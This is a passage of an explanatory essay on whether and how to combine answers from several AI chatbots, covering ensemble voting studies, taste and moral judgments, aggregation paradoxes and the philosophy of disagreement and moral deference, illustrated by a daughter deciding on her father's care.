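| Colombian law, 15 models | Manrique and colleagues | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Relations between sentences, 9 models | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

Voting scores between four and ten points higher than the average model. Some of that gain comes from including weak models that few people would consult, such as one that got only 65% of the medical questions right. A person whose three apps all run on leading models starts with more accurate answers and has less to gain. The top four models in the medical study were too close to rank. Even the best committee that Nananukul and Kejriwal could find with hindsight reached only 89.4%, about a point above the best single model. *BioEVAL* (2026) reports a similar ceiling on 359 bioengineering questions, where the best five-model vote, also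 picked with hindsight, scored 92.5% against 90.0% for the best model. On questions like these, a vote among three strong chatbots probably adds a point or two.

The gains can be larger in forecasting, where even good models are often wrong. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 questions about future events. The best division used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy by itself but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro barely reduced accuracy, because the two were largely interchangeable.

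Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared the strongest forecaster in each of 16 groups with pairs of weaker ones. They used earlier questions to set how much weight each member of a pair received. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Because each group had about 70 pairs, a few of those results may be luck. Adding more models to a pair did not reliably help.

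Douven's results show how much the accuracy of a combined forecast can depend on the weight given to each model. Without searching the web, fifteen models gave probabilities for 94 events that happened after their training ended. The plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. A formula with learned weights had an error of 0.241, better than any single model. It gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so when one of those nine rated an event more likely, the formula lowered its estimate. Someone at home can't use this method because they have no record of a hundred past answers from which to learn the weights.

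Without such a record, a person can still look for models that differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer open-ended prompts. They measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers that share many patterns compress well. They then picked sets of five models that had little in common by this measure and tested them on unrelated exam questions. By majority vote, these sets gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable sets. The number of right answers rose only slightly, so part of the benefit came from sets that reached no majority where more similar models would have agreed on a wrong answer.

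That is useful to someone who treats a split as a reason to look the answer up. In practice, agreement goes with accuracy to some extent, though the theorem on averages does not guarantee it. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% overall. So if the daughter's three models all answer six weeks, she has some reason to believe them, even though models share many of their errors.

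### Why people pass up the gain

People who consult several sources seldom average the answers or count votes. Tsuchiya and Baba note that people prefer to judge the opinions and pick one, and that doing so is rarely more accurate than following a simple rule.

One reason is that people misjudge averaging. Larrick and Soll found that people commonly expect the average of two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge. They overlook bracketing, which lets a guess that is too high offset one that is too low. The misunderstanding is only partial, since participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones.

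Soll and Larrick (2009) studied what people do with one other person's estimate and found that they mainly either choose one of the two estimates or average them. In their model, which strategy works better depends on the chance of identifying the more accurate judge, how much more accurate that judge is, and how far the two judges' errors overlap. Suppose the daughter has answers of 4 and 8 weeks and the truth is 5. If she always picked the better answer, she would miss by one week. If she picked blindly, she would miss by two on average. Averaging the answers gives 6, which also misses by one but takes no skill at judging models. Soll and Larrick were surprised to find that averaging was the more effective strategy.

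Choosing one source works better than combining several when that source is much better than the others and the person can tell which it is. In the panel on Colombian law, the best model was about 16 points more accurate than the average one, but it is doubtful that an ordinary user could have identified it. Manrique and colleagues also graded written answers, and those that addressed the question most directly tended, if anything, to come from the less accurate models. A user who chose a model by how well it responded to her question could easily have picked a poor one.

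People also give too much weight to their own opinion. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants averaged when combining other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. The experiment found that neither of two common explanations adequately accounted for this habit. One is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's, and the other is that they think they are better than the adviser. The result therefore gives little ground for expecting people to take chatbots' advice more readily because chatbots explain their reasons at length.

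The habit persists with more advisers. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* describes people who made an estimate and then saw two, four or eight others. They heavily discounted the opinions furthest from their own. Their estimates still improved substantially, though less than they could have. If the daughter first assumed that the wait would be about three weeks, she would be most inclined to dismiss the 8 among the answers 4, 6 and 8. If the true figure is 9, she would be dismissing the most accurate answer.

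The same habits can distort confidence. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and put some trust in agreement even when the opinions are not independent. As a result, people can be more confident in their less accurate judgments. The daughter might feel reassured by three models that all repeat one outdated figure. She might also dismiss three that answer 4, 6 and 8 weeks, even though their average could be only a week off.

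## Does the argument for combining opinions hold when there is no agreed answer?

In the argument for averaging, a model's error is the distance between its answer and the truth. When the daughter asks how long families wait for help at home, the truth is a number of weeks that somebody could look up. She could also ask three models to rate, from 0 to 10, how good it would be to keep her father at home with help. Averaging those ratings is just as easy, but it is less clear what the average should be close to. It could be the rating she would give herself after learning the facts and weighing the reasons, the rating people in general would give, or the morally correct rating, if there is one.

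The algebra works for any target, so the average rating's squared error will be no larger than the models' average squared error, whichever of these she cares about. But this doesn't show that the models' ratings are related to the target, or that she couldn't get closer by following one model. The evidence on personal judgments comes from human advisers, on topics such as music and jokes. Researchers have tested AI models against public opinion on value questions. The work on moral truth is mostly philosophical argument.

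### Her own considered judgment

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this target, which they call matters of taste. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018), in *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, asked whether people can use others' ratings to predict what they will enjoy themselves. No rating of a film is correct for everyone, but a prediction of how much one person will enjoy it can be checked once that person has watched it.

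*A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste* (Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda, 2022) describes a model in which the gain from consulting a crowd depends partly on taste discrimination. This is how clearly a person can tell what they like from what they don't, or the ratio of signal to noise in their judgments. Someone who knows jazz well will rate a record much the same on any day, while a newcomer is partly guessing and has more to gain from other opinions. The gain also depends on how varied the crowd is and how similar its tastes are to the person's own. These can conflict, because a crowd with nearly the same tastes as the person adds little beyond the first opinion, while a very varied crowd includes people whose tastes are no guide at all.

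IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a summary from Müller-Trede's business school, describes the two experiments. In the first, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the second, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, then watched and rated them a week later. In both, a simple average of other participants' ratings predicted a person's own ratings well, and a well-chosen crowd of 10 to 15 was large enough. Almost any outside opinion helped for unfamiliar items, but for familiar ones it was better to hear from people with similar tastes.

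Some of this gain may not help people choose between options. Fujisaki and his co-authors used Müller-Trede's formula to break the error of a prediction into parts. They had 56 people rate music from 0 to 100, once for how much they liked it and once for how much they thought people in general would like it. The average of the two ratings predicted other people's liking better than the first rating alone. Most of the improvement came from less extreme predictions. The part of the error due to ratings being too spread out fell by about half, while the part that reflects how closely two people's ratings rise and fall together barely changed. A more moderate forecast is better if the daughter wants to know how unhappy a decision will make her, but it doesn't help her work out which of two options she would prefer, because moving both forecasts towards the middle doesn't change their order.

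Enjoyment also differs from considered judgment. The people in the film experiment saw the films a week later and found out how much they enjoyed them. The daughter will find out how she feels about what she did, but she will probably never learn what she would have concluded after a month of careful thought.

The advisers in these experiments had also heard the music or seen the film. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports that students predicted their reaction to a five-minute speed date more accurately when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the date. Most people expect the opposite. A chatbot has no experience of moving a parent into a care home, though it can draw on what thousands of carers have written, which may partly make up for this. The daughter's friend who went through it last year has the kind of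 experience that helped in Gilbert's study.

### Finding the like-minded model

Suppose the three models rate keeping the daughter's father at home 2, 5 and 8, and her own considered rating would be 8. If she picks a model at random, her expected squared error is 15, the average of 36, 9 and 0. If she averages the ratings, she gets 5, with a squared error of 9. Averaging is better than picking at random, but much worse than finding the model that shares her values, which would reduce her error to 0.

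She doesn't need to be certain which model that is. Suppose she picks it with probability p and otherwise ends up with one of the other two at random. Her expected squared error is then 22.5 × (1 − p), which is below 9 only if she picks correctly more than 60% of the time. Guessing would make her right a third of the time. If her considered rating would be 5, the average is exactly right, so looking for a like-minded model can't improve on it and may do worse.

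Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, studied how much shared experience people need before such a search helps. They randomly divided 14,000 people who had rated 100 jokes into communities of 250. Their simulation compared each person's ratings of some of the jokes with those of the rest of the community, then used various strategies to predict which of two other jokes the person would find funnier. Copying the preference of a random member gave the right prediction about 54% of the time.

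For people who had rated only a few jokes, the best strategy was usually to average everyone's ratings, or those of everyone whose tastes seemed at all similar. After about 15 jokes, giving more weight to similar people, or averaging the ten most similar, worked better on average than averaging the whole community. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best strategy, however many jokes the two had in common, because a close match on a small sample is often luck.

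The results also varied a lot from person to person. The average of the whole community picked the funnier joke more than 70% of the time for people with mainstream tastes, but it did worse than a coin toss for people whose tastes ran against the crowd's.

People seem to follow some of this advice without being told. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* describes four studies of musical choices in which people with more discriminating tastes looked for an adviser like themselves rather than the majority view, and did so more than people with less discriminating tastes.

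The number 15 applies to jokes and communities of 250, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same figure for three chatbots and family dilemmas. But the daughter would still need some record of earlier value questions on which she had reached a settled view and seen each model's answer, and few people have one. Choosing the model that agrees with her on the present question would only find the one closest to what she thinks now, and she is asking because her considered judgment might be different.

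Similarity between models matters less for this target. *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 professional wine critics with 120 amateurs. The critics' ratings had an average correlation of 0.60 with one another, against 0.27 among the amateurs, but the critics predicted other people's ratings better because they were more consistent. Using both groups worked better still. Three models with similar and fairly typical values could likewise be a good guide for someone with typical values. A daughter who puts a promise above almost everything else is more like the people with unusual tastes in jokes, and she may do badly by averaging the models' answers.

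A panel might also do better if its members could decline to answer. In *Silence Routing*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) reanalysed the ratings from the 56 people who had judged music. Their simulation replaced some people's own ratings with their guesses about what others would like. This predicted individual tastes better than a plain average only if people could also stay silent about pieces they found hard to judge. Chatbots seldom decline to answer, as Huang found when models responded to moral dilemmas in their own words.

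### What people in general think

The daughter might instead want to know how others would see her decision, perhaps because she has to explain it to her brother and live among her father's neighbours. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested ten real models on value questions. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with about 32 commenters' verdicts on each, and rewrote the posts to make them harder for models to recognize. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. If 50% of commenters and 80% of a model's answers find the behaviour acceptable, the difference is 0.30.

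The average difference from human opinion was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and larger for the others. A council that pooled answers from all ten models scored 0.22, slightly better than the best single model, o1, at 0.23. Models came close to human opinion when commenters mostly agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, the difference rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable", where people were divided.

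The council did not vote, and its score depended on keeping the minority answers. In the example above, a majority vote would reduce 80% to "acceptable" and increase the difference from 0.30 to 0.50. So when a person wants to know the spread of opinion, a majority vote can remove that information.

Models may exaggerate majorities more generally. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons between models' answers and those people gave in the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models' preferences were close to the average human ones, but the models followed them almost without exception, while people were more divided.

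Russo and colleagues found something that worked better than adding models. For each judgment, they randomly drew a few values from those commenters tended to mention on similar topics, and told the model to consider them. This reduced the average difference from 0.22 to 0.08, and on contested dilemmas from about 0.31 to 0.05. The values came from the same collection of comments that the researchers used as the standard, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Still, the result suggests that the ten models were missing something about people's values that an eleventh would be unlikely to add. Ten values accounted for 82% of the values that models mentioned in their reasons, but only 35% of those that people mentioned. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of the people's. A daughter who hears about her father's autonomy from all three models can't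 infer that most people would put it first.

Even a perfect match with human opinion would not make a panel right. In many past societies, most people with a public voice accepted slavery, and a panel that reproduced their opinions exactly would have had a difference of zero on this measure and been badly wrong. Reddit's commenters are a particular group, and their verdicts are quick reactions to one side of a story. The daughter could learn what people think more reliably from an opinion poll than from any number of chatbots. But to treat popular opinion as evidence of what she ought to do, she has to assume people are usually right about such things, which is a claim about moral truth.

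### A moral truth

A jury theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the jurors vote, and the jurors are more likely than not to find it. Even if there is a fact about whether the daughter may override her father's refusal, a majority vote among her models would help only if they are usually right about such questions. Researchers can check this on factual questions by marking the models' answers. On moral questions, they would already need to know the correct answers to the disputed cases, which would make consulting a panel unnecessary.

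Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can reasonably reply that it is a modest assumption that models do better than chance on moral questions. Some cases are easy. Torturing someone for fun is wrong, and an adviser who denied this would be a bad one. People trust a doctor with hard cases partly because she handles the easy ones well, and they could trust models for the same reason. They can also check whether a model has its facts right, applies its principles consistently and ignores irrelevant details such as the wording of the question. Models have also learned from an enormous written record of moral argument, which may contain more moral insight than any one person has.

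A model can succeed on easy cases by repeating what nearly everyone says, so its success may not carry over to the harder cases people bring to a panel, where there is no such agreement. A moral blind spot that runs through the training text would affect every model, and people who share it would not think to test for it.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports an indirect test. The researchers pressed nine models to change their answers and compared how readily they moved towards and away from the answer marked as correct. A score of 1 means that pressure worked equally well in both directions, and a higher score means that it worked better towards the marked answer. The models scored 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. The contrast remained (1.77 against 0.94) on questions where at least seven of the nine had agreed beforehand. If models could partly track moral truth,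 we would expect pressure to move them towards it more easily than away from it, as it does with facts. The moral scores are therefore a worry for the moral realist, though not a decisive one, because the answers marked as correct on the moral questions are themselves somebody's judgments.

Researchers could grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict, but someone has to choose the criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares criteria written by people and by models for the same dilemmas, focusing on 100 where people seemed to have included the most points that the models left out. The points that only people included were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while those that only models included were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. Every model differed from people in the same direction. A panel of models grading one another's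 moral reasoning would therefore probably share a bias about what counts as good reasoning.

Anti-realists deny that there are the kind of moral facts that realists believe in, but they disagree about what follows. Error theorists think that moral claims try to describe such facts and are all false, so for them no panel can be accurate. Relativists think that moral truth depends on the standards of a person or a community. For them, the daughter's question is about her own considered judgment or about what people around her think, and the evidence on those targets applies. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes such as approval and disapproval. Many still say that some attitudes are better than others, for example because they are better informed or more consistent, and some call moral claims true in a modest sense.

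An expressivist or a relativist, like a realist, can therefore still think that the daughter's view would improve if one model pointed out a reason she had missed. That benefit comes from the content of a single answer, and it would be the same if the other two models disagreed with it. The jury theorem is about the benefit of following the majority, and nobody has shown that its assumptions hold on contested moral questions.

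### Why a compromise may satisfy nobody

Averaging helps most when answers differ because of random error. In Huang's tests, though, the differences between models' moral ratings were fairly stable, so averaging such ratings mostly blends consistent positions.

Someone who hears estimates of four and eight weeks can sensibly guess six, because the true wait could well lie in between. But there is often no sensible compromise between two moral principles. Suppose one model argues that the daughter must keep her promise never to put her father in a care home, and another that he must live where someone will find him if he falls. She could split the difference by moving him to a care home from Monday to Friday, but that would break the promise and still leave him with nobody to find him if he fell on a Saturday night.

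The waiting answer is to bring in help now and reconsider if things get worse. Its rationale is that his refusal should count for as long as he understands the risk and the risk stays tolerable. Someone has to think of that position and argue for it, because averaging a yes and a no doesn't produce it, even though it may look like an average of the other two answers.

Numerical ratings have a further problem, because models may use the scale differently. A week is the same length for every model, but a 6 from one model may not express as much approval as a 6 from another. Suppose one model rates the care home 8 and staying at home 4, while a second rates them 3 and 6. The care home wins on average, by 5.5 to 5. If the second model had the same view but used more of the scale, rating them 2 and 8, staying at home would win by 6 to 5.

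### Majority votes on linked questions

Voting avoids the problem of scales, but it can produce a set of answers that no reasonable person could hold together. Suppose the daughter breaks her problem into two premises and a conclusion. Would her father be much safer in a care home? If so, would that justify overriding his refusal? She should move him only if the answer to both is yes. Her three models might answer like this:

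| | Much safer there? | Would that justify overriding him? | Move him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respect answer | Yes | No | No |
| Waiting answer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model can be consistent while the majority accepts both premises of an argument and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is also called the doctrinal paradox, because legal scholars noticed it in courts. In the version given in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), most of three judges find that there was a valid contract, most find that the defendant broke it, and most find the defendant not liable.

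A court can prevent this by adopting a rule, and *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares two. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on the conclusion, but loses if they vote on each premise and let the conclusion follow. When both premises have right answers, we can compare how often each rule leads to the right verdict. The daughter has the same choice of rules, and her father stays under one but goes under the other. Her second premise is a value question, so she can't choose a rule by how often it is right.

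List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no rule for combining views can guarantee complete and consistent results on linked questions like these if it meets three conditions that look harmless. The rule must accept any consistent views the members might hold, treat all members alike, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition.

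The theorem does not apply when views have enough structure. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that majority votes are consistent if the members can be ordered in a single line so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Models that differed only in how cautious they were might fit this pattern. The three in the table can't, because the respect answer and the waiting answer reject the move for unrelated reasons.

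Averages can also be inconsistent with one another. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes this problem for averages and medians of linked estimates. If one model expects ten hours of help a week at £20 an hour and another expects twenty hours at £30, their weekly totals are £200 and £600, which average £400. But multiplying the average hours by the average rate gives £375. This £25 gap does little harm and is less serious than a majority that reverses its own conclusion.

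It is hard to say how often that would happen to someone consulting three chatbots, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. If three models' answers to both premises were coin tosses, the pattern in the table would appear about 9% of the time. Models that share most of their views would produce it less often. The daughter can avoid the paradox by not putting the second premise to a vote. She can combine the models' estimates of how much safer her father would be, and decide for herself whether that would justify overriding him.

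## What should a person conclude when the models disagree?

The daughter may have to decide for herself whether her father's refusal settles the matter, but she will do so after reading conflicting answers from three models. Philosophers have argued for some twenty years about how far a disagreement should change a person's mind. They rely mostly on imagined cases about human advisers, and their clearest cases concern questions of fact. A few recent papers extend the debate to AI systems, but hardly any consider several systems at once.

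### When two equals disagree

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) describes two friends who are equally good at judging horse races. They watch the same race, and one is confident that horse A won while the other is equally confident that horse B did. Elga thinks each friend should now consider the two answers equally likely to be right. This "equal weight view" is a strict form of conciliationism, the position that disagreement with an equally reliable judge is a reason to be less confident. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) defends a similar position and presents it as good news, because people respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence and other people's disagreement gives them a chance to correct for that.

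Elga's main argument is that any other policy would let people decide that they are the better judge without any evidence. Suppose each friend may be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disputed races, each could conclude that they had been right about 70 times and must be the better judge, even though they had seen no official results and had learned only that they disagree.

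The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how good each person's reasons were. Suppose a woman and a man draw different conclusions from the same crime statistics, and the figures support hers. On Kelly's account, as Elga describes it, she may keep her conclusion and he should change his. In a milder version, she should move towards his view, but less than halfway.

Kelly is surely right that disagreement doesn't erase the original evidence. If the daughter has read the figures on falls in care homes, a chatbot's contrary claim doesn't make them weaker evidence. But his reply gives her little guidance when she isn't sure who has read the evidence correctly, because people who misread evidence usually feel as confident as those who read it correctly.

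Conciliationism allows people to stay confident in some disagreements. In an example that Elga takes from Christensen, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first may stay confident, because an answer that looks so absurd is usually wrong. Elga's full rule is that your confidence should equal the chance of being right that you would have given yourself before thinking the question through, given what you later learn about the circumstances. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have given yourself an 80% chance of being right if the two of you disagreed on a hot day. When such a disagreement occurs, your confidence should be 80%.

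Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself disputed among philosophers. Its defenders have able colleagues who reject it, so by their own standard they should be unsure of it. This is a reason not to apply the view mechanically, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

### Do moral opponents count as equals?

If people had to give every intelligent opponent's view the same weight as their own, they would have to abandon most of their moral and political opinions. Elga thinks they can avoid this because they rarely count such opponents as peers. A peer, in his sense, is someone you would expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree about a given question.

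His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these linked questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, even if she admires Beth's intelligence and honesty.

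One could object that Beth also disputes the linked questions, so Ann has no right to assume her own answers to them and should perhaps treat the whole cluster as one large disagreement. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside her views on souls, pain and rights, she has too little left to form any opinion of Beth's moral judgment. The equal weight view then doesn't determine what she should do.

That may be true, but it helps Ann less than it seems to. If she has no independent reason to think herself more reliable than Beth, the lack of a verdict doesn't entitle her to stay confident. Christensen (2011) holds in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* that people should assess an opponent's credentials independently of their own initial reasoning about the dispute. Without a requirement like this, someone with a badly mistaken outlook could dismiss every critic for not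 sharing it. Elga does say that people should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. His rule covers only how much the bare fact of disagreement should count.

Even if Elga is right that Ann and Beth can discount each other's opinions, his argument gives someone comparing chatbots much less reason to discount a model's. He accepts that people who share most of an outlook and differ on a few issues should give each other's opinions significant weight. Leading models are in roughly that position, since they gave the same verdicts on most of Machidon and colleagues' moral cases and rank broad values much as people do. A person with typical values therefore can't easily dismiss a model, or prefer one model to another, on the grounds that a model's values are opposed to their own. Someone with unusual values sometimes can. For example, if the daughter believes that children must obey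 their parents even in middle age, and all three models reject this, Elga would let her discount their advice about her father.

### Can a chatbot be a peer?

Elga's definition of a peer depends only on how likely an adviser is to be mistaken, so a program could meet it without having beliefs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, similarly argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities", sources in a much better position than the user to know about some subject. Some philosophers reserve that status for those who have beliefs and can communicate their reasons. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, which counts against the requirement. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, is more cautious and uses human testimony as a model for reasoning about AI without claiming that a program literally testifies.

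Lange's examples include medical scans and financial forecasts, where later events can show who was right. The daughter has no such track record for value questions, so she has little basis for judging whether a chatbot is more reliable than she is, less reliable or equally reliable.

The daughter's past disagreements with the chatbots might give her some basis for trusting one over another. Fritz's *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* retells an example from the philosopher David Enoch, whose judgments about military action are easily swayed by emotion, while a colleague's are more careful. They have often disagreed at first, and Enoch has come to agree with the colleague over time. This gives him a reason to trust the colleague's judgment about the next military action. The daughter could likewise notice that she keeps coming to agree with one chatbot. But she would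 also come to agree with a chatbot that was merely persuasive, so she should be able to say what changed her mind.

### Watching others disagree

Most of this literature is about a person who has already reached a view and discovers that a peer rejects it. The daughter may have a leaning, but she is mainly watching three advisers disagree. She didn't do the reasoning behind any of their answers, so she can't favour one as her own, and she may not have studied the evidence closely enough to tell which adviser has read it correctly. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* uses this outside perspective to support equal weight, since an onlooker would have no reason to prefer one of two equally reliable people.

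A factual example shows that such a spectator should return to their original confidence when two equally reliable, independent models disagree. Suppose the daughter thinks there is a 50% chance that a falls alarm would work in the garden, and that each model is right about such things 70% of the time, independently of the other. One model says yes, which raises her confidence to 70%. The second says no. The first answer multiplied her odds by 70/30 and the second multiplies them by 30/70, so she is back at 50%. If she had started at 60% because of something she read in the manual, she would end at 60%. The second answer cancels only the confidence she gained from the first, which she would have kept if she had stopped there.

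If the third model's answer is yes, her confidence returns to 70%, as if she had asked only one model. If all three answers had been yes, it would have been about 93%, but only 70% if the models were all repeating the same web page. She can't do this calculation for the question about her father's refusal because she has no figure to use in place of the 70%.

Some philosophers think that a reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. When authorities conflict, nobody can follow that advice without first choosing among them. Lange rejects it even for a single AI system and treats the system's output as one reason to weigh with others. On Lange's account, a user should by default defer strongly to a system that has proved more reliable than she is. She should withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

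- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

The daughter could cite nearly all of these. Nobody has shown that chatbots are reliable on questions about duties to parents, the models share some leanings, they disagree with one another, and she knows things about her father that she hasn't told them.

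### What a split can mean

How she should respond also depends on why the models disagree. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* likewise argues that doctors who disagree with an AI system need to distinguish types of disagreement before deciding how to respond.

The models may be answering different questions. "Should I move him?" could mean "Am I entitled to?", "Would it be best for him?" or "Could I live with myself if I didn't?" One model could answer that the person asking isn't entitled to move him, and another that moving him would be best for him, without contradicting each other. That difference gives her no reason to lower her confidence in either answer, but she does need to specify which question she is asking.

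The models may also disagree about a fact, such as whether the father would fall less often in a care home. His daughter can ask each model whether its recommendation would change if its assumption were false. If so, she should look for better information before she worries about moral principles.

One model may have made a mistake. For example, it may have overlooked the sentence in which she wrote that her father manages his own money, and treated him as unable to decide. As with the $280 restaurant bill, she can set that answer aside, but only after she finds the error. Being outnumbered isn't a sign of error, since the odd answer out may reflect something that the other two models missed.

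If the models still disagree after she has clarified the question, checked the facts and looked for mistakes, they probably weigh the same considerations differently. This is some evidence that the question is close, and more facts about falls won't settle it. Whether she should also doubt her own answer depends partly on whether there is a moral truth she could have missed. If relativists are right, two models might each be right by a different standard. Christensen restricted a later discussion of disagreement to subjects where nobody disputes that there are facts, and Elga invites readers who doubt that moral claims are factual to substitute a political claim that clearly is. So the leading defenders of conciliationism don't claim to have settled what she should do if there is no moral truth.

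### What agreement can mean

Suppose instead that all three models tell her not to move him. Elga accepts that a large majority of peers should outweigh a person's own judgment. If you get one answer to a sum and 99 people who are equally good at arithmetic all get another, you should become extremely confident that they are right. He specifies that the 99 must have assessed the question independently. If they all copied one person's working, their agreement counts as only one opinion.

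Agreement among advisers is good evidence to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if the answer were wrong. Three models that share training material and blind spots might well have agreed even on a wrong answer.

For the same reason, a persistent disagreement between such similar models may deserve more attention than one between strangers. If models usually agree, a question that still divides them when the daughter rewords it is probably more evenly balanced than most, or leaves out something important.

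### Should anyone take moral advice on trust?

So far, the models' verdicts have counted as possible evidence of what is right. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with basing moral beliefs on such evidence, even when the adviser is reliable. In an example from *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie asks Maggie, an expert on the matter, what she thinks of vegetarianism. Maggie says that eating meat is wrong, and Melanie believes her without asking for the arguments. If Melanie already knows every relevant fact about animals and farming, this is "pure" moral deference, and it seems odd in a way that asking Maggie for directions would not.

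Sarah McGrath treats the oddness of moral deference as a puzzle for moral realists. If there were moral facts that are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems odd because it usually looks like deferring to someone no better placed to judge than yourself, which seems suspicious on any subject.

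Hills (2013) gives a different explanation in *Moral Testimony*: a person who defers may gain knowledge but misses out on moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, she must be able to follow an explanation, give it in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases that nobody has explained to her. Suppose the daughter keeps her father at home only because two chatbots recommended it. If he then starts leaving the gas on, she won't know whether the reason for keeping him there still applies.

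Hills also thinks that such a decision, even if right, would lack moral worth, because the daughter would not be acting for the reasons that make it right. She would be like a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him he should. But Hills describes understanding as an ideal and allows exceptions. Someone whose moral judgment is poor may do better to follow good advice, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy a temperate person by having one.

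Hills credits the philosopher Robert Howell with the related worry that beliefs taken on trust may not fit the rest of a person's outlook. Consulting several models could make this worse. The daughter might follow one model's advice about her father's independence and another's about her teenage son's, and act on conflicting principles without noticing.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people take moral advice all the time and are often right to. An engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. Unlike the friend, they have a stake in the answer, so they have good reason to trust the friend's judgment over their own. Sliwa thinks people in this position may do better to avoid further reflection, because it gives them a chance to talk themselves out of good advice. An exhausted daughter who would be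 relieved to hear that the care home is best should consider that she might do the same.

Sliwa explains the odd cases differently. If a man at a lakeside phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit, his ignorance disturbs us, but given that ignorance, he is right to call. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, also accepts that understanding is valuable but denies that this makes it bad to rely on reliable testimony.

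But Sliwa makes an exception for controversial questions, and compares them with a painting that may or may not be a Monet. If distinguished experts disagree, the owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. A person who asks one trustworthy friend about eating meat is in a similar position, since another equally trustworthy friend might have given the opposite answer.

Hills and Sliwa therefore give the daughter much the same advice, for different reasons. If the models disagree about whether her father's refusal is decisive, she shouldn't simply adopt one model's verdict. On Sliwa's account, the disagreement gives her a reason not to defer. If she had heard only one model's confident answer, she might not have realized that the question was controversial.

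### Using the reasons instead of the vote

In earlier work, Hills went further and argued that disagreement alone shouldn't change a moral belief at all. Hills thinks people should base moral beliefs only on evidence that could explain why something is right or wrong. New information about how farms treat animals could explain why eating meat is wrong, but the fact that somebody thinks it's wrong could not.

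Fritz replies that losing confidence is different from deferring. Suppose Wanda forms her moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons, but becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have studied a question longer disagree with her. She can still explain her beliefs, apply them to new cases and act on them for the right reasons, so she hasn't lost any understanding. Suspending judgment can also help, because it leaves the question open for further thought. The daughter can therefore let the models' disagreement lower her confidence without adopting an answer just because most models give it.

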